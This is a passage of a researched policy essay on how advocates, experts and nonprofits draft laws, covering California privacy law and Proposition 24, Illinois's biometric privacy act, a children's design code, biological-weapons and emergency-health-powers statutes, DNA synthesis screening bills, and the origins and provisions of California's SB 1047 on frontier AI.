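Ross did not want to withdraw. The three had agreed in writing that the majority would decide, and that they would accept a bill if it gave them 90 percent of what they wanted. She lost two to one and signed the withdrawal, which needed her signature because she was an official proponent. Jezebel reports that she was locked out of her work email days later.

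She had warned that companies mostly shared data instead of selling it, and so could escape the narrower definition. She was right, and the change in definition did more damage than the week of late amendments that critics complained about. By 2020 companies including Google, Facebook, Amazon and Spotify were claiming that the right to opt out did not apply to their practices, according to a Consumer Reports analyst quoted in KQED's *Californians Say Yes to Expanding Nation's Toughest Data Privacy Law*.

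### Proposition 24

Ross also predicted that without the initiative as a "hammer," lobbyists would weaken the Act before it took effect in 2020. The companies did try, but CalMatters reported that neither side had won any major change by the end of the 2019 session. Soltani said that exemptions for insurers and the car industry had passed, and that one very large company had nearly slipped in a small amendment exempting itself. Mactaggart decided that he would have to fight such bills every year, so he returned to the ballot. He argued that the companies had nearly unlimited resources and would eventually win if nothing stopped them. The events of 2019 only partly support him, because the legislature mostly held firm, though Mactaggart and his advisers were watching every bill.

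He wrote the 52-page Proposition 24 with Hertzberg, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). It let consumers stop companies from sharing their data for targeted advertising as well as from selling it, correct errors, and limit the use of sensitive information such as health, race and precise location. It also removed the 30-day grace period and tripled the maximum fines for violations involving children. But consumers still could not sue over most violations, and businesses handling the data of between 50,000 and 100,000 people were now exempt unless they met another test.

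Mactaggart paid for nearly all of the campaign. Dunne (2020), in *Privacy Experts Split on Calif.'s Prop 24*, reported in late October that Mactaggart had given almost $5.9 million, while opponents had raised about $158,000. His final total was $6.5 million, about two-thirds of which went on gathering signatures. The technology companies that had raised millions in 2018 spent nothing this time. Ross thought they had quietly gotten what they wanted. CalMatters suggested instead that they had learned how bad it looked to campaign against privacy.

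The privacy movement split over the measure. Consumer Watchdog, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports supported it, while the ACLU of Northern California, the Consumer Federation of California and Ross opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position and called the measure "a mixed bag of partial steps backwards and forwards."

EFF's main objection was to "pay for privacy." The 2018 Act already let companies charge people who refused the sale of their data, within limits, and Proposition 24 exempted loyalty programs from those limits. A supermarket could deny a discount to shoppers who didn't let it track their purchases, which would put the most pressure on the poorest people. EFF also wanted companies to ask permission before using data, since few people change a default setting. Soltani replied that Mactaggart had wanted this too, but had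 switched to an opt-out after experts warned him about the First Amendment.

Much of this dispute arose because opponents compared the measure with the law they wanted, which included a right to sue, while supporters compared it with what the legislature was likely to pass or leave in place. The supporters' comparison was more realistic, since a bill to expand consumers' right to sue had failed in 2019. But Mactaggart did not need legislators' votes to put his text on the ballot, so he could have proposed the stronger version and chose not to.

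The groups opposed to the measure also objected to how Mactaggart had written it. In the state's voter guide, they accused him of taking input from technology companies behind closed doors while rejecting almost every suggestion from 11 privacy and consumer groups. Mactaggart admitted in Techwire's *Proposed Privacy Initiative Could Tighten On Business, Cost State Money* that he had refused parts of the advocates' letter, saying "unfortunately, that's life." Media Alliance's *No On Prop 24* (2020) dismissed the measure as one multimillionaire's opinion and doubted that he understood the privacy problems of a low-income single mother or an undocumented immigrant. The drafters had invited comments more widely than in 2018, and legislators held a public hearing at which business groups testified. But the legislators could not change the text, and Mactaggart made the final decision on every suggestion.

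In November 2020 Californians approved Proposition 24 by 9,384,625 votes to 7,305,431, or 56 percent. The result gives the law a stronger claim to popular consent than most statutes have, though few voters can have read its 52 pages. Goldman told KQED that many voted yes because they mistakenly believed they would otherwise have no privacy rights. The vote is stronger evidence that Californians wanted more privacy protection than that they supported the law's specific terms.

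Proposition 24 is easier to amend than most voter-approved laws. The legislature can change it by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purposes. Goldman called this limit a one-way ratchet that would leave the law mostly unchanged for a lifetime. Richard Holober of the Consumer Federation of California feared that companies would use the same limit to challenge amendments that strengthened privacy, because under the measure legislators were also supposed to consider the effect on business.

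These fears have not come true so far. In 2023 the legislature passed the Delete Act, which regulates companies that trade in personal data. The Opt Me Out Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires web browsers to offer a setting that tells every site not to sell the user's data. Both are separate statutes that add to the voters' law, so they do not show how easily legislators could correct a mistake in it, which Goldman wanted them to be able to do.

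### The agency and its first cases

Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first US agency devoted to privacy, and guaranteed it $10 million a year. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of its five-person board, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker appoint one each. Soltani became its first executive director in 2021, and Mactaggart joined the board in 2022. Like Joseph Goffman at EPA, they helped carry out a law they had helped to write. Their knowledge of the text was useful, and Mactaggart had one vote among five, in public meetings, under rules that bind state officials. But companies with a case before the agency could face a board member who had campaigned for years to regulate them.

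The agency took years to punish any large company. Its board fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million in September 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) lists later enforcement, including a $2.975 million fine for FedEx, 17 actions against data brokers and a joint case in which General Motors paid $12.75 million over data from its cars. The agency ordered the clothing company Filson to stop selling or sharing data from customers' devices until Filson could certify that it was complying. Nine of the 12 cases in the agency's *Board decisions* from late September 2025 through August 2026 involved the Delete Act. The attorney general also still enforces the privacy law and won $1.8 million from Lyft in October 2026.

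The agency accused Hertz of failing to process browser signals that automatically opt a person out of data sales. Opponents of Proposition 24 had told voters in 2020 that it would let companies ignore these signals, a hotly disputed claim that proved wrong in practice. Their prediction of a "slap on the wrist" has held up better. A fine of under $3 million is trivial for a company the size of FedEx, although the required changes to its systems may cost more. Californians have no general right to sue, so they depend on how many cases the two offices can bring.

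### Illinois: a unanimous vote and a wave of lawsuits

Ten years earlier, Illinois had passed a law that used the opposite method of enforcement and attracted almost no attention. Pay By Touch had let shoppers in Illinois pay at grocery stores and gas stations with a fingerprint. It went bankrupt in 2007, and a court approved the sale of its database. People can replace a stolen credit card but not their fingerprints. The Illinois branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a membership group that mostly defends rights in court, led the effort for a new law. Senator Terry Link introduced the bill in February 2008, and it became the Biometric Information Privacy Act that October.

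Before a private company takes a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of a face, hand or eye, the Act requires it to tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get written consent. The Act also bars companies from selling the data. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue and collect $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, plus lawyers' fees. After the lawyers take their share, all of the damages go to the people whose data the company took, unlike the penalties under Proposition 65.

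*BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, a 2023 paper by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, describes how the bill passed. Representative Kathleen Ryg gave a short speech about Pay By Touch. The presiding member asked for discussion, but nobody spoke, and the House voted 113 to 0 without any questions about the size of the damages or why individuals, and not only the attorney general, should be able to sue.

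Few people sued before 2015. Then lawyers noticed that many employers were using finger scanners as time clocks without the required consent. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a boy whom Six Flags had fingerprinted for a season pass, that a person could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation, and the number of cases jumped. In February 2023 the court ruled against the restaurant chain White Castle, holding that a company broke the law again with every scan. For an employee who clocked in and out on 250 days a year, that meant 500 violations, worth at least $500,000. White Castle estimated that the case could cost it $17 billion.

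The court acknowledged that the result could be ruinous and invited the legislature to reconsider. In August 2024 Illinois changed the damages rule. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's data by the same method now commits one violation, so the employee in the example would recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. The legislature kept individuals' right to sue. The ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* lists other bills the group opposed, which would have given companies 30 days to correct violations or created exceptions for time clocks and security. None of them had become law.

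Employers are right that nobody on the House floor debated the law's reach. The findings in the text Link introduced also support their case, since they cover payments and security screening but never mention workplaces. But the same text gave individuals the right to sue and specified both sums, and it was public for months. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covered government agencies as well as companies, but the final law left the agencies out. So some people did examine the bill and bargain over it, but not in public. Employers who would later pay millions had no reason to look, since few of them used fingerprint clocks in 2008.

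It is also unclear how much the drafters are to blame for the later trouble. The bill set damages "for each violation" without saying whether daily scans counted as one violation or hundreds, and a sentence settling this could have prevented the White Castle ruling. Other disputes come from later readings of the text. Myers (2025), a law review author unrelated to the tobacco negotiations, argues that courts have gone beyond the Act by applying it to face data taken from photographs, which its definitions exclude.

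Littler argues that other states protect people better by leaving enforcement to officials. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general could enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but the first suit under it came 13 years later, in 2022. Meta settled that suit in 2024 for $1.4 billion. A determined official can therefore win more than private lawyers do, since Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a private suit in Illinois over its face-tagging feature.

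The ACLU also used the law it had promoted to sue Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service. In 2022 the company agreed to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. Critics can fairly say that the ACLU wrote a law for its own use in court. But every other Illinois resident could also sue under it, and judges decided whether the ACLU's use of it was justified.

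### A British code in California

Drafters can also bring in a law that already works elsewhere. The 5Rights Foundation, a British children's charity founded by the filmmaker and peer Beeban Kidron, had campaigned for the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets standards for online services that children are likely to use, such as high privacy settings by default. 5Rights then sponsored a California version, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022.

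The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to assess the risks their products posed to children, and to either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. It barred uses of children's data that could harm them, as well as "dark patterns," designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. The foreign charity that proposed the Act had no members in California who could vote out its leaders, but legislators could compare its proposal with a code already in force, which is rarely possible with a first draft.

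That experience left open whether the text would survive in an American court. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued under the First Amendment, and in 2023 a federal judge blocked the whole Act before it took effect. An appeals court upheld part of that order in 2024 and sent the rest back to the judge. The judge blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and the appeals court narrowed the order again in March 2026.

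Both sides claimed to have won. Reuters (2026) reported that the court had thrown out most of the injunction, while NetChoice counted five of the six substantive provisions it had challenged as still blocked. These accounts are compatible because the court restored many provisions that NetChoice had not challenged individually. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the judges also lifted the block on the age-estimation rule, but found the limits on data use and dark patterns probably too vague to enforce. The duty to assess risks also remains blocked, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective*. California could delay enforcement further, as it agreed to do during an earlier round of the case (Holland & Knight, 2026).

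The vagueness ruling shows what the drafters lost when they moved the code from Britain, where a regulator publishes detailed guidance on what counts as harmful to children and can revise it. California put similar phrases, such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, into a statute with heavy penalties, and American companies can ask a court to strike down unclear limits on speech. Legislators can write narrower definitions, and Ariel Fox Johnson, a lawyer who filed a brief for Common Sense Media in support of the Act, reads the recent rulings as a guide for doing so in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026).

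## Experts writing for governments: biological weapons, epidemics and DNA synthesis

Mactaggart could appeal directly to voters because most of them have some opinion about who sees their data. Few voters have an opinion about a germ warfare treaty or the checks made on DNA orders. In biosecurity, which aims to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks of disease, drafters mostly have to persuade officials, scientists and a few companies. These are also nearly the only people who can find mistakes in the text.

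### A treaty without a criminal law

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Article IV requires each member country to take "any necessary measures" to enforce the ban at home. The United States ratified the treaty in 1975, but Congress passed no law making it a crime to possess such a weapon.

In 1985 the Council for Responsible Genetics, a small nonprofit that campaigned on genetic engineering, began pressing for a US law to implement the Biological Weapons Convention. At a briefing for Congress that September, Francis Boyle, a law professor at the University of Illinois, argued that the Reagan administration was abusing the treaty's exception for defensive research. The Pentagon was paying university scientists to study rare diseases, officially to develop vaccines, and Boyle believed that the same work could produce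 weapons. The council then asked him to help draft a bill. He worked on it with the council's scientists and with biotechnology companies, which did not want to make weapons and supported the idea.

In *FBI Knows Who Was Behind Anthrax Attacks*, Boyle says the administration fought the bill "tooth and nail" because it knew that he and his allies meant to stop the Pentagon's program. The opposition ended when George H. W. Bush took office in 1989. The campaigners then heard that the bill would do better in Congress if they presented it as a defense against weapons in the Third World, and they agreed. Boyle insists that they did not change the text.

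Senator Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat in his first year in office, introduced the bill as S. 993, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act. His staff looked for scientists who could vouch for it. On July 14, 1989, Kohl (1989) wrote to Joshua Lederberg, the president of Rockefeller University, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on biological weapons. Kohl asked whether criminal penalties were a good idea and whether they would help the United States demand that other countries obey the treaty. Lederberg would be abroad during the hearing, which was 12 days away, so Kohl asked for a written opinion for the record and apologized for the short notice. The questions were open, but a scientist with so little time to answer could do little to change the bill.

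The Senate passed the bill on November 21 by unanimous consent, a procedure that needs no recorded vote if no senator objects. Kohl told supporters the next day that such legislation had first come up in 1973 and that neither chamber had endorsed it before. He said the bill would make it a crime to possess a biological weapon or help a foreign nation acquire one, let the attorney general seize such weapons, and leave peaceful research alone.

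A House subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on May 1, 1990. The contents list of the House Judiciary Committee's *Biological Weapons Act of 1989; Inter-American Convention on International Commercial Arbitration* (1990) names Kohl, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and the top lawyer of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as speakers. A Monsanto executive and the ambassador who had led the American delegation in the biological weapons treaty talks sent statements. Neither Boyle nor the council is on the list. Meselson testified that the Senate's bill would fulfill the country's duty under the treaty without threatening research or commerce, and would protect biotechnology scientists from "false suspicions of weapons-directed work." Bush signed the Act on May 22.

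It is hard to tell how much of Boyle's wording reached the statute. He says the text did not change, but that rests on his word, in an article that also accuses the FBI, without proof, of knowing who mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001 and refusing to arrest them. In his letters, Kohl calls the measure "my bill" and traces it to the treaty, without mentioning the council. The treaty defines what it bans, so two drafters working separately would have written similar clauses. The bill also passed through a Senate committee, and the Justice Department wrote to the House about it the day before the hearing. Boyle most likely supplied an early draft whose main idea survived, but nothing in the hearing record or the letters confirms that his wording did.

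The Act did not do what Boyle intended. It exempts work for protective and other peaceful purposes, as the treaty does, and the Pentagon went on studying dangerous diseases. Boyle later complained that the Clinton administration had expanded the research, which he called a clear violation of the Act. If he had been right about what the law prohibited, presenting the bill as a measure against terrorists would have misled the members who let it through without objection, because they would have unknowingly shut down a defense program. But Kohl's description of the bill proved accurate.

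### Emergency powers in nineteen days

Hardly anyone objected to the 1989 Act, which put obligations on people who wanted to make weapons. Twelve years later, experts wrote a bill under which ordinary people could be confined to their homes, and both the left and the right attacked it.

On October 4, 2001, doctors diagnosed inhaled anthrax in a Florida man, the first of five people to die from spores sent through the mail. Days later the general counsel of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the Center for Law and the Public's Health, run jointly by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins Universities, for a model bill. The states hold most of the legal power over quarantine and vaccination, and many of their laws were decades old, including Hawaii's quarantine law, which dated from 1869. The center posted the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act on October 23. The CDC supported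 the center, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for the drafting.

Lawrence Gostin, the center's director, explains in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2002) how the seven drafters worked so fast. He was already writing a broader model public health law for a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation project. The team borrowed heavily from existing state statutes, partly to keep out radical new powers and partly because legislators would trust language that other states had already adopted.

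The Act has some duties that apply all the time. A planning commission prepares for epidemics, and doctors, pharmacists, veterinarians and laboratories must report suspicious illnesses within 24 hours. The stronger powers begin only when the governor declares a public health emergency, which requires three things:

1. An illness has appeared or is about to.
2. Its cause is bioterrorism, or an infectious agent or toxin that is new or that health authorities had previously brought under control.
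3. It is highly likely to cause many deaths or serious disabilities, or to expose many people to an agent that could seriously harm them later.

A deadly new virus would meet this test, unlike an ordinary flu season. After the declaration, health officials may take over hospitals and medical supplies, and close or decontaminate buildings. The state must pay an owner whose clinic it uses for patients, but not one whose contaminated property it destroys. Officials may examine, vaccinate and treat people, isolate the sick and quarantine those exposed. They must use the least restrictive means, such as confinement at home, and a confined person can go to court with an appointed lawyer. Officials who act under the law are liable only for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

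Gostin maintains that the Act does not let anyone vaccinate or treat people against their will, while the ACLU, in its *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, objects to an unchecked power to order "forced treatment and vaccination." They disagree because, under the drafters' revised text, officials cannot inject people by force but can confine those who refuse if that is necessary to protect others. People can still choose between a vaccine and quarantine, but that choice is narrower than Gostin's description suggests.

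### The critics and the second draft

The ACLU agreed that public health laws needed updating, but it objected that a governor could declare an emergency without a judge, that the definition of an emergency was loose enough to cover HIV, and that the Act made doctors hand over medical records without basic privacy protections. George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that bioterrorism was a federal problem and that an emergency did not require giving up civil liberties. He and colleagues in Boston compared the Act to "the old soviet model of public health."

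On the right, the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons warned that the Act "turns governors into dictators," and ALEC, itself a source of model bills, also opposed it. The criticism usually credited to the Heritage Foundation came from a guest speaker, Sue Blevins of the Institute for Health Freedom, whose remarks Heritage published. Blevins (2002), in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, called the Act part of a "long-standing agenda," noting that a 1999 article had a similar plan. She was right that the ideas predated the 2001 attacks, but Gostin had published them openly in a law review, and a team starting from nothing in October 2001 would probably have written a worse bill.

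The drafters had asked for comments, and tens of thousands of people downloaded the text. On December 21 they posted a second draft. Gostin and Blevins between them describe these changes:

| Subject | October draft | December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Loose enough that critics feared its use against people with HIV | Bioterrorism, or agents that are new or previously controlled |
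| How legislators can end an emergency | Two-thirds vote, after 60 days | Simple majority, at any time |
| Refusing vaccination, treatment or isolation | Criminal penalties | Isolation or quarantine if needed to protect others |
| Rationing | Names firearms and alcohol | Covers "other commodities" |
| Who holds the powers | State officials | State and local officials |

Gostin presents the revision as normal drafting in a democracy, and the critics did win real changes on the first three subjects. He has the stronger argument on HIV, which the second draft almost certainly excludes. He is also right that states need their own powers, because local health departments would usually detect an outbreak first, and that a few people will refuse to stay home whatever the risk to others. But the bill gained a check as basic as ending an emergency by simple majority vote only because critics objected.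 By then, according to the ACLU, governors or legislators in states including Massachusetts, California and New York had already called for adoption, and Blevins reports that states were working from both drafts. Posting an unfinished bill during a panic is riskier than posting an unfinished article, because states may enact it.

Gostin writes that a model law should "draw its legitimacy from recognized sources of authority." For this law he lists existing statutes, government exercises that simulated attacks, and a conference of senior experts in April 2001. These are sources of knowledge, but none gave a say to the people the state might confine, which is a serious gap by Scharpf's standard for rules that restrict liberty.

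### What the states did with it

On December 5, 2001, lawmakers from nearly a dozen states went through the first draft line by line at a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures in Washington and called it "bad" legislation. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the researchers had not consulted state lawmakers before circulating the draft. Representative Ken Svedjan of North Dakota compared the provisions on health facilities to "a government takeover," and Senator Chris Steineger of Kansas thought the draft too strict for any state.

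Gostin names the same conference among the organizations that contributed. Both accounts can be true, since a national association's staff can comment on a draft that its members have never seen. The input test depends on the members' involvement, because they would have to defend the bill to voters.

Legislators still found the Act useful as a checklist. Steineger said it would be "saleable" in that form, and Senator David Matsuura of Hawaii had already used it that way to draft two bills, one of them replacing the 1869 quarantine law. Gostin accepted the idea, and the conference later published a formal checklist based on the Act. This gave legislators control they seldom have over an outside draft, because they used the experts' list of problems but wrote their own solutions.

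It also makes adoption hard to count. Blevins, using ALEC's figures, said that 24 states had introduced versions of the Act and that New Mexico, South Dakota and Utah had passed one. Gostin, counting up to October 1, 2002, found bills in 36 states and the District of Columbia, and put 20 states and the District in a second group. He writes in one passage that these 20 "passed bills," but in the note that names them he says they had enacted, or would probably soon enact, legislation "influenced by" the Act.

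The counts differ partly because Blevins spoke earlier in 2002, and her published text notes that more states had acted since. The rest of the gap arises because ALEC looked for the model bill, while Gostin included any law that had drawn on it. Wisconsin is inactive or defeated in ALEC's count but among the 20 states in Gostin's, which is possible if the legislature dropped the full bill and used parts of it elsewhere. Gostin's note is the safer guide, so by October 2002 at most 20 states and the District had passed something that drew on the Act, and an unknown but smaller number had adopted most of it. The critics at the December meeting came from Hawaii, which is among the 20, Kansas, where a bill had not passed, and North Dakota, where none had been introduced.

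### Screening orders for DNA

Companies now make DNA to order from sequences that customers send as computer files. This speeds up medical research but could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Screening means checking, before shipping, whether the customer is legitimate and whether the sequence is dangerous. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to private groups that wrote screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government issued its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards.

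In 2024 the Biden administration required researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. The rule did not cover private buyers, and about a fifth of orders still go unscreened, according to an estimate in *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026). S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would close that gap. Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector.

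The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department, which would have a year to write the rules. The rules would cover anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Sellers would have to check every order against a government list of worrying sequences and verify their customers. Auditors would test them at random intervals with mock orders. The attorney general could sue individuals who break the rules for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. Private citizens could not sue, so the bill would not create a lawsuit business like the one that grew up around Proposition 65. Universities with a good record could get faster review, and clearly harmless products would need no customer checks.

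The department would have to review and update the rules at least every two years, so unlike the acid rain cap, they could keep up with the science. But delegation also moves the important choices out of the bill. The law's cost and effectiveness will depend on the list of sequences, which the department would draw up with industry experts, academics and researchers. Few other people could comment usefully on the list.

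### Who shaped S. 3741

Three nonprofits did the most visible work around the bill, and none claims to have written it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works mainly on AI policy, made proposals to the White House six months before the bill appeared. Its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) praised President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research as an approach that "puts America First." The day before the bill's introduction, ARI published *Competitive Compliance*, written with a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute. *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (Rocco) announced ARI's endorsement of the bill. The timing suggests that ARI knew the bill was coming, but it does not show that ARI supplied any text.

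The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, also endorsed the bill. NTI said the bill "aligns closely" with its own recommendations to Congress, which is a claim to have influenced the bill, not to have drafted it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the two senators and said many leading American firms already met the standards.

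The bill has other likely sources. Its opening findings cite the Government Accountability Office and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created and which had recommended screening. Members of Congress had introduced two related bills in 2023. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), presented screening as a way to keep American leadership in biotechnology. As in 1989, supporters chose an argument that suited the administration in power, though this time nobody seems to have had a different purpose in mind.

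None of the three groups named its donors when it backed the bill. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that also funds much AI safety work, has been a large funder of both the Johns Hopkins center and NTI's biological program. Their endorsements are therefore less independent of each other than they look, although both groups had worked on biological threats for years and a shared funder does not make their arguments wrong. ARI does not name its funders in its report.

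### What industry wants

Companies that already screen have reason to want a mandate, because their competitors save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins center, report that the DNA maker Twist and the biotechnology company Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that larger companies can bear the costs more easily, so a mandate could protect those companies from newcomers. R.J. Reynolds made the same accusation about Philip Morris and the tobacco bill.

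Hovde and colleagues think the danger is small. Four companies dominate bulk orders, but dozens of smaller ones make specialized DNA, where screening is a small part of the cost. Free screening software exists, including a tool from the nonprofit IBBIS, and many firms already have to screen because they sell to researchers with federal grants. Nearly everyone they interviewed said the biggest cost came from not knowing how much screening was enough, which a clear federal standard would settle.

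The last two points are persuasive, since a firm that already screens for some customers would pay little to do it for all of them. But even with free software, companies must pay skilled staff to examine flagged orders, which is the most expensive step, and a small company has fewer orders to spread that cost over. The bill does not exempt small companies. Hovde and colleagues expect the department to allow them lighter paperwork, which the text permits but does not require. Their evidence on industry opinion is also one-sided. According to a footnote, their claim that many companies favor a mandate comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for legislation.

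The forecast of benefits is equally uncertain. The report cites a British analysis that estimated £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, and projects roughly the same return in the United States. Most of that return comes from making a catastrophe slightly less likely, and nobody can observe the probability of an attack that has not happened. Forecasts of what cutting sulfur would cost could at least be checked within a few years, but a screening law could succeed completely without producing any result to measure. Legislators therefore have to judge the reasoning behind the estimate, and most will rely on the same experts who want the bill.

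Scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening, which GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) described as a rare point of consensus. Agreement among people with different employers and politics is better evidence of broad support than three endorsements from nonprofits, though small companies that might lose business are less likely to have organized a letter of their own.

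### Where the bill stands

Congress has moved further on a narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which the House passed on July 21, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2025). The bill directs work on technical standards for screening but would not require private companies to screen. A broader House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, 2026).

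On November 5 the White House replaced the 2024 rule with a stricter one, which takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, and a government laboratory will test the screening tools instead of relying on companies' own statements. A researcher who violates the rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. The rule makes legislation somewhat less urgent, because Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that about three-quarters of American life science research has federal funding. But it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later president can change it.

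A week afterward, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* asked Congress to merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and listed what the combined bill should contain. NTI wants it to cover sales to foreign customers, which S. 3741 leaves out, and to have the government verify the screening tools. Anyone can read and dispute this list before a legislator adopts it, which was not true of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' talks with Philip Morris. Neither bill had become law by then, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so NTI is aiming for passage early in the next Congress.

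## AI safety groups as bill writers, 2024 to 2026

NTI published what it wanted in the DNA screening bill but did not claim to have written any of it. AI safety groups had a more formal role in California as outside sponsors of SB 1047. After Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, Encode Justice, one of its sponsors, helped sponsor a narrower bill that became law in 2025. Much of the wording of New York's AI safety law came from that bill.

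### Where SB 1047 came from

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, came to AI safety through people he met. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten collected accounts from anonymous supporters. It cites a report that Wiener attended a series of "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. A former girlfriend of the blogger also went to Wiener's office to explain the dangers, and worked out in the car what to say.

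Sen. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, named and quoted all three sponsors, so their sponsorship was public from the first day. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, whose stake in an AI company later became an issue. Encode Justice is a youth movement founded by teenagers. Economic Security California Action wants the gains from AI to be widely shared and contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that cannot afford their own.

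It is unclear who wrote the first draft. Astral Codex Ten credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail, but the blogger only guesses that the Center for AI Safety provided the technical expertise. The guess is reasonable because the center was the only sponsor built around AI research. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the bill "Senator Wiener's legislation," as an outside sponsor normally would. The blogger had also heard of a deal to combine the economic group's wish list with the safety groups'. Such a deal would have made political sense because CalCompute offered universities and startups a benefit in a bill that otherwise imposed duties on large companies.

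### What the bill required, and how it changed

The March 2024 version of the bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, applied to any AI model trained with more than 10^26 calculations and to any model likely to perform as well. Wiener's office said that no model that powerful existed yet and that training one would cost over $100 million.

The bill would have required a developer to decide, before training a covered model, whether it could reasonably rule out certain dangers. These included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and causing at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could rule them out would certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury. One that could not would have to guard the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write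 and follow a safety plan. After training, it would have to test the model, and it could not release one that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

One definition would have given groups like the sponsors a continuing role. Developers would have had to follow "covered guidance," which included safety practices that experts in "academia or the nonprofit sector" generally recognized. A nonprofit's recommendations could have become a legal duty without another vote. This is defensible because such groups had much of the expertise on these dangers in 2024, but a trade association that wrote a similar clause for itself would have drawn complaints.

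By June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had proposed changing the bill to remove the option of certifying a model as safe in advance, so that every covered developer would have the same duties. It also proposed outside audits from 2028 and a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, academia and open-source developers but none reserved for safety groups. The committee's summary of the new text does not mention covered guidance.

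The definition of a covered model had also narrowed. It no longer included cheaper models that performed as well, and only the legislature could lower the new $100 million cost threshold. This reassured startups, which had feared that the rules would apply to them as training became cheaper.

The committee's staff improved the sponsors' draft but also argued for it. Their analysis opened with a long quotation from AI company employees warning of human extinction and called the bill's safeguards "the bare minimum that Californians should expect."

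### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta, trade associations, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, counted 165 opponents on the industry side. Elon Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic became more favorable after Wiener accepted some of the changes it proposed. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the final version 49 to 15, and the Senate then approved it 29 to 9.

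One of the main arguments concerned open models, which anyone can download and change. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source community. This was wrong, because the June text required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But the developer did have to take reasonable precautions against disaster from copies that others had retrained, if the retraining used less than 3 × 10^25 calculations, 30 percent of the amount that brought a model under the bill.

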